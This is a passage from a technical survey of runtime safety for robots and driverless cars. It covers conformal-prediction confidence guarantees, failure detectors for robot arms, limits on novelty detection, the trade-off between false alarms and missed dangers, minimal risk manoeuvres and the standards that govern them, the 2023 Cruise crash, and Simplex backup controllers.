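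The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected. By their formula, about one in a hundred calibration sets of 400 would give a rate of 81% or less. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, they calibrate with a stricter error rate, which is about 11% for N = 400. This means using the 357th score instead of the 341st.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent examples. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one example and scores it by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step.

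The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen tests on a real robot, the plans met the 85% target but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. It could still fumble an object after choosing the right one. The guarantee also assumes that the vision system has described the scene correctly and that the person who answers makes no mistakes.

Conformal prediction's most important assumption is that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If a robot calibrated in an office kitchen moves to a house full of unfamiliar utensils, its scores may be higher than before, in which case the chance of ranking in the first 341 is no longer 85%. Nothing in the procedure would reveal this. The method is therefore good at resolving ambiguity in familiar settings but much less dependable for detecting unfamiliar ones.

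### Failure detectors for robot arms

KnowNo decides whether to ask before the robot moves. Other detectors watch the movement itself, and researchers have published many of them since 2025.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) presented FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs, because robots fail in too many ways to collect examples of every kind of failure. A small network scores how unusual each moment looks compared with past successes. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold for flagging failure that varies during the task, since normal scores differ between reaching for a towel and folding it.

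This guarantee differs from KnowNo's. Because the calibration runs are all successes, it limits how often the detector will flag a successful run, but not how many failures it will miss.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that the detector flags and the share of successes that it does not flag. Random guessing gives 50%. Their best scoring methods averaged about 76% on four simulated tasks and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill.

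They also tested the methods under changed conditions. For the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they used a green towel, though the robot had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under the original conditions, some methods flagged almost every successful run. These runs were often slow and jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but nobody can collect such runs for an unforeseen change. *Foresight* (2026) acknowledges that its own guarantee has the same limit, and *SAFECAST* (2026) explores whether deliberately altered examples can make a detector more robust.

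A detector for a single task is of little use to a general-purpose robot. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) reads such a model's internal activations, which are similar across tasks when the model is failing. Unlike FAIL-Detect, it needs examples of failure for training. On simulated tasks not used in training, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The researchers also tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks.

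Several newer detectors check for more specific signs of trouble. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks the relationships between objects that matter for the task, with a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three real tasks, against 65.2% for the best alternative. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts what the scene will look like after a proposed action and estimates the risk before the robot moves. Huang and colleagues' surgical detector checks whether the latest camera image fits the preceding images and commands.

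| Detector | Tasks | Accuracy | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Four simulated; two on a two-armed robot | Balanced accuracy of about 76% simulated, 74% real | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
| Liu and colleagues | Folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes on a real robot | Balanced accuracy of 71%, 90% and 80% | In separate simulated tests, about 40% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100% |
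| Huang and colleagues | Two simulated and two real surgical tasks | 95.6% of failures caught; false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs | On average, 0.98 seconds after the failure began |

An early alarm is of little use unless it is also accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get an excellent detection time by flagging every run immediately. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated comparisons, an older method raised its alarms 16% of the way through a run on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. In their experiment with a real robot, Liu and colleagues let the robot continue after each alarm, so the results do not show how many failures an intervention would have prevented.

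The surgical results are the most impressive, but they depend heavily on the test conditions. They come from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the same method caught only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera. The researchers also staged most of the failures, for example by making the gripper open. The detector caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. The false alarm rate is based on 2 alarms in 80 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

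Calibration on only a few runs is also fragile. Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs per task and an error rate of 5%. The conformal formula sets the threshold at the score ranked (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19th from the bottom, which is the highest of the 19. One odd but successful run could raise the threshold a lot and cause the detector to miss failures.

### What no novelty detector can promise

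In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked how much detection methods could improve. In their setting, a learner trains only on examples from known classes, then must classify new inputs from those classes correctly and label all others "unknown". The problem counts as learnable if, as the training data grows, some method's error approaches the lowest error that its family of rules allows. The method must do this at a guaranteed rate for every permitted combination of known and unknown inputs.

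A machine provably cannot learn to detect unknown inputs reliably if they can overlap with known inputs without restriction. Suppose the training data contains many dark, smooth patches of road, all of them safe wet asphalt. In one city, the unknown hazards are all trenches, so a car should drive over the dark patches. In another, many of the unknown hazards are patches of fresh concrete that look identical to wet asphalt, so a car should stop. The training data is the same for both cities, so any method will learn the same rule for both, and that rule must be wrong in one of them, however much data the machine has.

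Another of their theorems covers inputs that never overlap. Learning can still be impossible if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of rules has limited complexity. The proof relies on a condition that any learnable problem must meet, which also appears in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a follow-up paper. If π is the share of unknown inputs and "min" means the lowest error that any rule in the family can achieve, the condition is

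min(total error) = (1 − π) × min(error on known inputs) + π × min(error on unknown inputs)

The condition requires a single rule in the family to do as well on both parts as the family can do on each part separately. Doing well on one part is easy, since a rule that labels everything "unknown" never misses an unknown input. But for some combinations of inputs, a limited family has no rule that does this well on both.

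These theorems rule out a guarantee against every possible unknown, but a particular detector may still perform well on the streets of San Francisco, where the unknowns are limited to things that turn up on streets. Fang and colleagues found conditions under which learning is possible, such as a finite set of non-overlapping inputs and a rich enough family of rules. The results also do not apply directly to a learner that trains on examples of failure, as SAFE does, although the difficulty returns when a completely new kind of failure occurs.

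*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. This definition lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case, whereas the stronger one requires a single amount to be enough in every case. An engineer relying on the weaker definition still doesn't know in advance how much data is enough.

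The overlap argument also implies that when two things look identical to a camera, more video will not help distinguish them, but another sensor might. A probe that measured the firmness of the ground could tell concrete from asphalt, though a taxi is unlikely to have one.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 driving decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of the dangerous decisions but also flags 1% of the safe ones. A million decisions would turn out like this:

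| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous decisions | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe decisions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

There are about 100 false alarms for every real one. To bring the ratio down to one to one, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% without missing more dangerous decisions. If the car makes ten decisions a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

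Laboratory tests hide this problem because they contain so many failures. SAFE used equal numbers of successes and failures for each real task, and Huang and colleagues tested their detector on four times as many failures as successes. If a surgical robot failed in 1 operation out of 1,000 and the detector performed as well as it did in the laboratory, it would raise about 26 false alarms for each correct one. That might be tolerable if an alarm only made a watching surgeon look more closely, but probably not if each one stopped the operation.

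One remedy is to run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If the second had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. But detectors that use the same camera make some of the same mistakes, so the second may reject real alarms.

### The pressure to ask less often

A company can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Waymo's cars have been both too cautious and not cautious enough about water on the road. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* mentions a recall in May 2026 after cars drove into flooded roads. Wilkins's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* describes a car that held up traffic in Austin because of a shallow pool. If a car cannot measure the depth of the water, raising the threshold will leave fewer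 cars stranded at puddles but send more into floods.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the situation is dangerous, A the cost of asking and M the cost of missing a danger. If a request always prevents the harm, the car should ask whenever

p × M > A

If an unnecessary request costs $1 and a missed danger costs $10,000 on average, the car should ask for help whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 10,000. Most of its requests will then be unnecessary, but this policy has the lowest expected cost.

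Companies notice a car's requests for help more easily than the dangers it fails to recognize. Each request takes up an employee's time and may delay a passenger, and managers can count requests daily. Missed dangers are rare, and many do no harm only because of luck. Koopman warns that tracking how often cars ask for help works against safety if managers also press for fewer requests.

Suppose the company in the million-decision example raises the threshold so that the detector flags only 0.1% of safe decisions but catches only 90% of dangerous ones. Requests fall from about 10,100 to 1,090, which looks like a large improvement on the company's dashboard, but missed dangers rise from 1 to 10. At the costs above, the company saves about $9,000 on requests and causes an extra $90,000 in expected harm, some of which falls on other road users.

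A small fleet can run like this for a long time without a serious incident. Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* lists wet concrete among the problems a company starts to encounter when it grows from about 10 cars to 100. A threshold that seemed safe with 10 cars may not have been tested, and growth also increases the pressure to cut requests because the company needs more agents to answer them.

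To find out what the detector misses, a company could have people review a random sample of the moments when a car did not ask for help. With the higher threshold, only about 1 in 100,000 of those moments would be dangerous, so the reviewers would see very few. Reviewing the cases that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it would miss any hazard that the software had confidently classified as ordinary road.

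## Stopping safely without a person

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm in a car with nobody at the wheel, the car has to stop itself safely. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre because it ends in the minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, sets minimum requirements for the manoeuvre in cars and other light vehicles. The aim is the safest stop possible, which is often not the quickest, because hard braking in fast traffic risks a collision from behind.

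### From the alarm to the call for help

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour on a motorway when its main power supply fails and a spare takes over. The car can still sense, steer and brake, but one more fault could disable it, so its software starts the manoeuvre.

ISO's triggers for the manoeuvre include failed parts, the limits of the operating domain, and a Level 3 user who ignores a request to take over. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) collected nearly 30 more specific reasons, including flash ice, radio dead spots and passengers who grab the controls. The ISO standard does not cover how a car should detect such events or decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the software cannot switch itself back to normal driving.

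The software next needs a place to stop. In the example, it checks whether the motorway has a clear shoulder and whether the lanes in between are free. If it cannot confirm all of this with the sensors that still work, the car stays in its lane. ISO expects the software to keep looking for a less risky option throughout the manoeuvre. ISO also accepts that the car may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a live lane, if that is the least dangerous choice.

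The car then slows and, if it can, steers towards the chosen place. Its ordinary collision avoidance keeps running, so it can still brake harder if another vehicle cuts in. UN experts broadly agreed that a car should signal to other road users when it begins the manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. Hazard lights that come on only after the car has stopped would give the drivers behind it much less time to react.

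After stopping, the car holds itself still and calls for help. If a manufacturer's safety plan includes a remote operator, EU rules require the car to have cameras that show the operator the cabin and the surroundings. A power fault could disable those cameras or the car's radio link, and the operator would then depend on passengers or people sent to the car.

All of these steps require the driving software to be running. If a fault disables it completely, a separate function in the vehicle should bring the car to a controlled stop along its current path. ISO calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

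### A hierarchy of stops

ISO 23793 divides the manoeuvre into three types, which differ in how much of the car has to be working:

| Type | What the car does | What it needs to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering | Obstacles ahead |
| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes and follows its lane | Also the edges of the lane |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Brakes and changes lanes to leave the traffic | Also vehicles in the lanes it must cross, and the shoulder itself |

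A straight stop is a poor choice at high speed. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs nearly 100 metres to stop. If it went straight for that distance on a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, it would end up nearly 5 metres to the side of its original path, which is more than the width of a lane. From 50 kilometres per hour, it would need only 24 metres and would drift about 30 centimetres. The standard therefore limits the speeds at which a car may use the simpler types of stop.

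The usual rule is to attempt the most protective stop the car can still perform and to switch only to a simpler one. A car heading for the shoulder can stop in its lane instead if another sensor fails. A car that has begun an in-lane stop should generally not attempt a lane change, because that demands more from an already impaired vehicle.

In *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), researchers at Keio University worked out which ways of stopping become unsafe when each of a car's sensors fails. Their model car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. Without its front camera, it can't detect lane markings, so even staying in its lane becomes risky. Other failures make it unsafe to change lanes to one side. The researchers' software adds imaginary objects to represent hazards that the failed sensors might have missed, then picks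 a manoeuvre that avoids them. This reduced the risk of collision in three simulated highway scenarios. However, the researchers assume that a failed sensor sends no data at all. A sensor that sends plausible but wrong data would be harder to handle, because the software would not detect the fault and so would not compensate for it.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström et al., 2021) argued for hierarchies of this kind because faults vary so much. Stopping immediately on a motorway because of a minor sensor fault is more dangerous than the fault itself, but a car that can only respond by driving to the shoulder has no plan for a fault that prevents it from getting there. The hierarchy can also include responses that keep the car moving. Some researchers have proposed restricted operating domains in which a damaged car continues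 at lower speed, perhaps as far as the next exit.

To judge whether a stop is acceptable, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would consider how often the car makes such stops, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone or something resolves the situation. A simple way to combine these factors is

risk from standing = stops per mile × minutes per stop × risk per minute in that position

Suppose one fleet stops in live lanes once every 10,000 miles and takes 20 minutes to clear each car. Another fleet stops ten times as often but clears each car in 2 minutes. Both spend 2 minutes in live lanes per 1,000 miles, so their stopped cars pose the same risk, although the second fleet performs more manoeuvres, each of which adds risk. A company can therefore make its stops safer by sending help faster, even without improving its driving software.

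### Should a stop in a live lane count?

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about San Francisco's power cut, thinks the standard definition of the minimal risk condition is circular. If the term covers whatever stopped state a particular system can reach, any system that reliably stops somewhere will reach it. A system that reaches it without human help is, by definition, Level 4. The classic Level 3 car, which stops if its driver does not respond but cannot be relied on to get to the shoulder, would therefore count as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

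In the Stanford CIS post that introduced the deer example, Smith proposes replacing the single term with two. The "attainable" condition is the best stop possible given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in the driving system. The "expected" condition is the stop that a fully working driving system could make with the same vehicle on the same road. To meet the "expected" condition, the car must at least stop outside active traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

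A car that stops in its lane because a blizzard has suddenly blocked a narrow road for everyone meets both conditions. It meets only the attainable one if it stops there because its driving system had no adequate backup power, so developers can't lower the target by building a worse system.

The distinction affects how regulators might classify robotaxis. Smith wrote that a Waymo car would arguably be Level 3 if, while waiting for remote advice, it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. That classification would be a problem for the service because Level 3 relies on a person to take over, and its cars have nobody on board to do so.

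The main standards are more permissive. ISO accepts an in-lane stop as a way to reach the minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the guidance that accompanies the new UN rules. The text lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as examples of acceptable end states. One practical argument for this approach is that a car's options depend on the fault and the road, and engineers need a name for the state in which it ends up.

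Smith's attainable condition would give them that name, so this is a weak reason to reject the floor. Smith himself raises a more serious objection. His proposal requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator belongs on, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. He replies that SAE's standard already draws this line elsewhere.

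Kröger and Brettin would change the operating domain instead of the definition. They suggest that a car should perhaps not use a road, even one its software can handle, if an automatic stop there would leave it in an unacceptable position. This would prevent the danger instead of relabelling it. But a strict version of this rule could close long bridges, tunnels and many narrow streets to driverless cars, even though human drivers use such roads every day without a guaranteed place to stop.

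SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to the UN group, comes closer to Smith's position. It says that after leaving the operating domain, a car must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, and that having a fallback user does not justify a lower standard. But because the car must only "aim" to do this, a system that usually fails could still comply.

A floor would also miss some of the stops that annoy city officials. Under the ISO standard, a temporary stop within the operating domain is part of normal driving, not a minimal risk manoeuvre. A robotaxi waiting in a junction for a remote agent's answer might therefore never enter the minimal risk condition, and a rule about where that condition may occur would not apply. Covering these stops would require a separate limit on how long a car may pause in a live lane.

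The vocabulary has become more modest. In 2020, UN experts chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and uses the best available solution, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). A late round of edits to the 2026 rules, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. The new term describes a car stranded in a live lane more accurately, but nearly any stop would satisfy it. Smith, who wants a minimum standard, calls the change unfortunate.

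Regulators may not hear about the disputed stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the UN text requires manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach the condition, but not when the car reaches it in an unsafe place. The text also does not define an unsafe stopping place.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The argument for getting out of traffic doesn't hold when someone is trapped under the vehicle, as happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a woman crossing Fifth Street at Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The human driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

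Cruise's engineers had designed the pullover for a different type of crash. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed in November 2023, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it protects the passengers and lets traffic pass, but this car had hit a pedestrian in a frontal collision and should have stayed where it was.

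Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's lower legs remained visible to one of the car's side cameras. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. The car stopped because the software treated implausible wheel movement as a vehicle fault, not because it had found her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

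A camera had her legs in view, so more sensors would not necessarily have prevented this. The software lacked a rule that a person who disappears after a collision may be under the car. Koopman and Widen consider it "highly problematic" for a vehicle to move before locating a pedestrian it has just struck. Such a rule would be easy to write. If the car was tracking a pedestrian just before an impact and cannot find that pedestrian afterwards, it stays still and calls someone. Cars following this rule would sometimes block lanes after harmless collisions.

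This is compatible with Smith's floor, because a person trapped under the car is part of the surroundings that prevent it from leaving the lane. But a developer who trained or tuned a car mainly to clear the road could easily get the priorities wrong. The crash also shows why the shoulder cannot always rank first in the hierarchy of stops. The right choice depends on what has just happened, and if the car misjudges that, the manoeuvre that is normally safer can become the more dangerous one.

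Cruise suffered more from its handling of the aftermath than from the software fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and said the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published it in January 2024. The firm found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them.

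Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024, it agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the federal safety regulator's claim that its crash reports were incomplete, and another $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### When stopping gets in the way

Most complaints about automatic stops concern obstruction rather than injury. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of these incidents definitely harmed anyone, although they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies.

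Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, compiled a table of 11 entries from seven public sources. These include local television reports, a court document and a submission by San Francisco's transport agency. A single hearing in California's legislature supplied five of the entries. Tandon and colleagues assigned each entry to one or more parts of the driving system:

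| Part of the system | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: detecting and recognising things | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines |
| Planning: choosing where to go | 6 | Cars sheltering from a storm in Austin partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp |
| Control: carrying out the movement | 7 | About ten robotaxis froze together in San Francisco's North Beach |

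The numbers add up to 18 because seven entries appear under two headings. They are weak evidence of which part fails most often, because the entries differ so much. One covers repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses and streetcars, another covers a single car that San Francisco police pulled over for driving without headlights, and a third covers a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. Outsiders also usually can't tell from a news report whether a car stopped because it misread the scene or because it read the scene correctly but responded badly.

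Although the study is about stopping, four of the 11 entries describe vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still or kept out. One entry covers the cars that entered emergency scenes. In another, a car drove away from police during a traffic stop, and in a third, the car without headlights moved forward after the officer had walked away. The fourth is the Cruise crash. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for the additional harm to the pedestrian, but the car dragged the pedestrian because it started moving again. The other seven entries support their main point, that a car can minimise its own risk of a collision while making things worse for everyone around it.

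The table includes no mileage, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate or compare robotaxis with human drivers, who also break down in traffic and block ambulances. Tandon and colleagues call it a small sample, partly because of inconsistent reporting. Companies and public agencies keep separate records, and no central register covers stops that do not end in a crash.

Their preferred remedy is a car that can take instructions from people at the scene. They cite a system that recognised traffic officers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke or a firefighter's improvised wave would be harder to handle. Taking instructions would help when a working car has stopped in the wrong place, but if the car cannot move, police officers need a quick way to take the wheel or push it aside.

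### Getting out of the stopped state

Kröger and Brettin argue that most work on automatic stops ends too early, when the car comes to rest. The car's position may become more dangerous as traffic builds or darkness falls, and someone has to decide whether to leave it there, return it to traffic or move it slowly to a better place.

The right choice depends on the road and on why the car stopped. In a live motorway lane, the car should normally move as soon as possible because traffic is approaching it at high speed. But a damaged car might swerve into the next lane, a remote operator could lose the connection halfway through the move, and drivers who have noticed the stationary car may not expect it to start again. On a motorway shoulder, staying put may be safer than rejoining fast traffic, even if the original problem has gone. For example, a car that stopped for heavy rain could wait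 for a tow after the rain had passed. On a city street, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped cars, so there is usually more time to decide.

To explore these choices, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants and drew trees of yes-or-no questions for five of the reasons on their list. In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre and stop safely, but in some it would have continued driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic to reduce the risk, sometimes with part of its driving system still faulty. Sometimes the operator has to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. The trees do not include probabilities, so they do not show how often an operator would face each situation.

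Rules differ on whether a person must be involved in resuming operation after a stop. Kröger and Brettin report that under the ISO standard, resuming operation always requires human interaction with the system. The EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Under German rules, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the car cannot move away by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

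Self-checks are adequate before restarting after some stops, such as one caused by a lost radio link that has since returned. They are much less convincing after a collision, because they rely on the same sensors and software that misjudged the crash. Human involvement is therefore easier to justify for restarting than for stopping, and a person approving a restart can take a minute to decide.

### What current rules require

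In June 2026, the UN voted on two texts with similar content. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. The vote did not make the rules binding.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. It is still a draft, according to a United Nations notice (2026). It will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each party should start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law, but it can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. Global Technical Regulation 26 therefore has no common starting date.

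According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. They specify when a car must reach the mitigated risk condition, but not how or where it should do so. The proposed guidance adds that the car should be completely stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. A manufacturer that relies on in-lane stops would have to persuade an approval authority that they are acceptable on the roads in question, and authorities could disagree.

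The guidance is not binding, and the UN forum is not due to give it final adoption until 2027. Further changes are likely. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that China, the EU, the United States and four other governments asked in November 2026 for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, begins to lift this limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour.

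A car with this feature must go directly to the minimal risk condition if it detects damage or misuse. If it only appears to have left its operating domain, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once it has confirmed its location. It may leave the minimal risk condition when a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away. Stopping is a much better fallback in a car park than on a motorway, which probably helps to explain why the EU began with car parks.

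China has gone further towards binding requirements for ordinary roads. Its standard GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs gives 1 July 2028 as the date for all other types, although an earlier news report said August. SESEC's summary, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, says a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it has to stop driving.

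A Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during that manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This rules out the simplest designs, which can only brake in their own lane. The trade site EVMagz described an earlier draft under which the manoeuvre could include a lane change and a stop that did not obstruct traffic. Of the three sets of rules, China's therefore seems to come closest to the minimum that Smith wants, though a car that can change lanes may still not find a shoulder.

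Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in June that a Level 4 system must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the task of driving. EVMagz reported that the draft still allowed assistance from a robotaxi control centre, and TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects the final text covers. These reports are consistent if a remote agent may advise the car but the car must be able to drive and stop safely without that advice. On this reading, Waymo's approach would be allowed in principle, but a design that needed a remote driver to steer a failing car to the shoulder would not qualify as Level 4.

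Local rules can add requirements for what happens after a vehicle stops. Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies that test or demonstrate driverless vehicles to send staff to an immobilised one within 15 minutes. Few rules limit how long a car is stranded as well as how it stops.

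## Backup controllers for machines that cannot simply stop

A car in trouble can usually brake and wait, though it may block a lane. A fighter jet, a quadcopter or a walking robot would hit the ground if its controls failed. Its fallback has to keep it flying or balanced, so engineers add a backup controller, a simpler program that they can check far more thoroughly than the learned controller.

### The Simplex design

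Engineers call the usual arrangement Simplex. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the thinking behind it and questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when developers write several different versions of it. Foo, in slides with the same title, summarises the finding that splitting a development budget between versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the parts fit together. Having one simple, reliable component that can perform the critical functions matters more. A backup that differs from the main system therefore helps only if it also gets enough engineering effort to be dependable.

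Sha (2008) illustrates the principle with a sorting program. A fast new program sorts a list, and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, the computer sorts the list again with bubble sort, a slow method that programmers have proved correct. The system always returns a correct list, whatever is wrong with the new program. Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a human did the sorting.

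A computer can discard a badly sorted list, but a robot cannot take back a movement. A physical machine therefore has to catch the mistake before acting on it:

1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, proposes an action.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the machine would be in at the next check.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the action.
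4. Otherwise, the decision module rejects the action and switches control to the backup.
5. When the machine is well clear of danger, the decision module can switch back.

The recoverable set consists of the states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it satisfies every safety limit. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the backup, starting there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a wall 1 metre ahead is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no backup could prevent the crash. The recoverable set also depends on the backup, and one that can steer as well as brake will have more recoverable states than one that can only brake.

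### When the backup has to take over

Suppose that a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its backup controller can only brake. The brakes take effect after a delay t and then slow the vehicle at a constant rate b. The vehicle travels v·t during the delay and v²/(2b) while braking, so its state is recoverable only while

gap > v·t + v²/(2b)

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 4.5 + 18.75, or about 23 metres. The decision module has to switch before the gap shrinks to that distance. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the threshold should be nearly 25 metres, or slightly more if the learned controller might be accelerating.

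Changing one condition at a time, and ignoring the interval between checks, gives these results:

| Condition | Smallest recoverable gap |
|---|---|
| Dry road, accurate sensor, 0.3-second delay | 23 m |
| Sensor may overstate the distance by 2 m | 25 m |
| Slower sensor raises the total delay to 0.8 seconds | 31 m |
| Packed snow reduces braking to 2 m/s² | 61 m |

Snow makes by far the largest difference, and a vehicle has trouble measuring a road's grip before it brakes. If the decision module is still set for a dry road, it will switch to the backup controller at 23 metres, and the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. This can happen even if the backup controller has no bugs and the proof of its safety is valid, because the proof is based on a road with more grip.

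A vehicle's safe speed also depends on its sensor's range. If fog prevents the sensor from detecting anything more than 20 metres away, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second on a dry road cannot stop in time for an obstacle that appears at that distance. It would need to be travelling at less than 13.8 metres per second before it detected the obstacle. A decision module can handle this by lowering the learned controller's speed limit whenever visibility drops.

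Other road users also move, so a fixed gap is often not enough. The 2022 study *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a decision module that repeatedly calculates every position the vehicle and others around it could reach in the next short period. The software switches to the backup controller if the area the vehicle could reach overlaps with an obstacle or with the area another vehicle could reach.

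### The price of caution

If an engineer assumed packed snow everywhere, the backup would constantly interrupt the learned controller on dry roads. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce these interruptions for mobile robots. Their software recalculates the region in which a backup is safe as conditions change, and it can choose between several backups. It kept a robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, including when the main controller had learned by copying examples.

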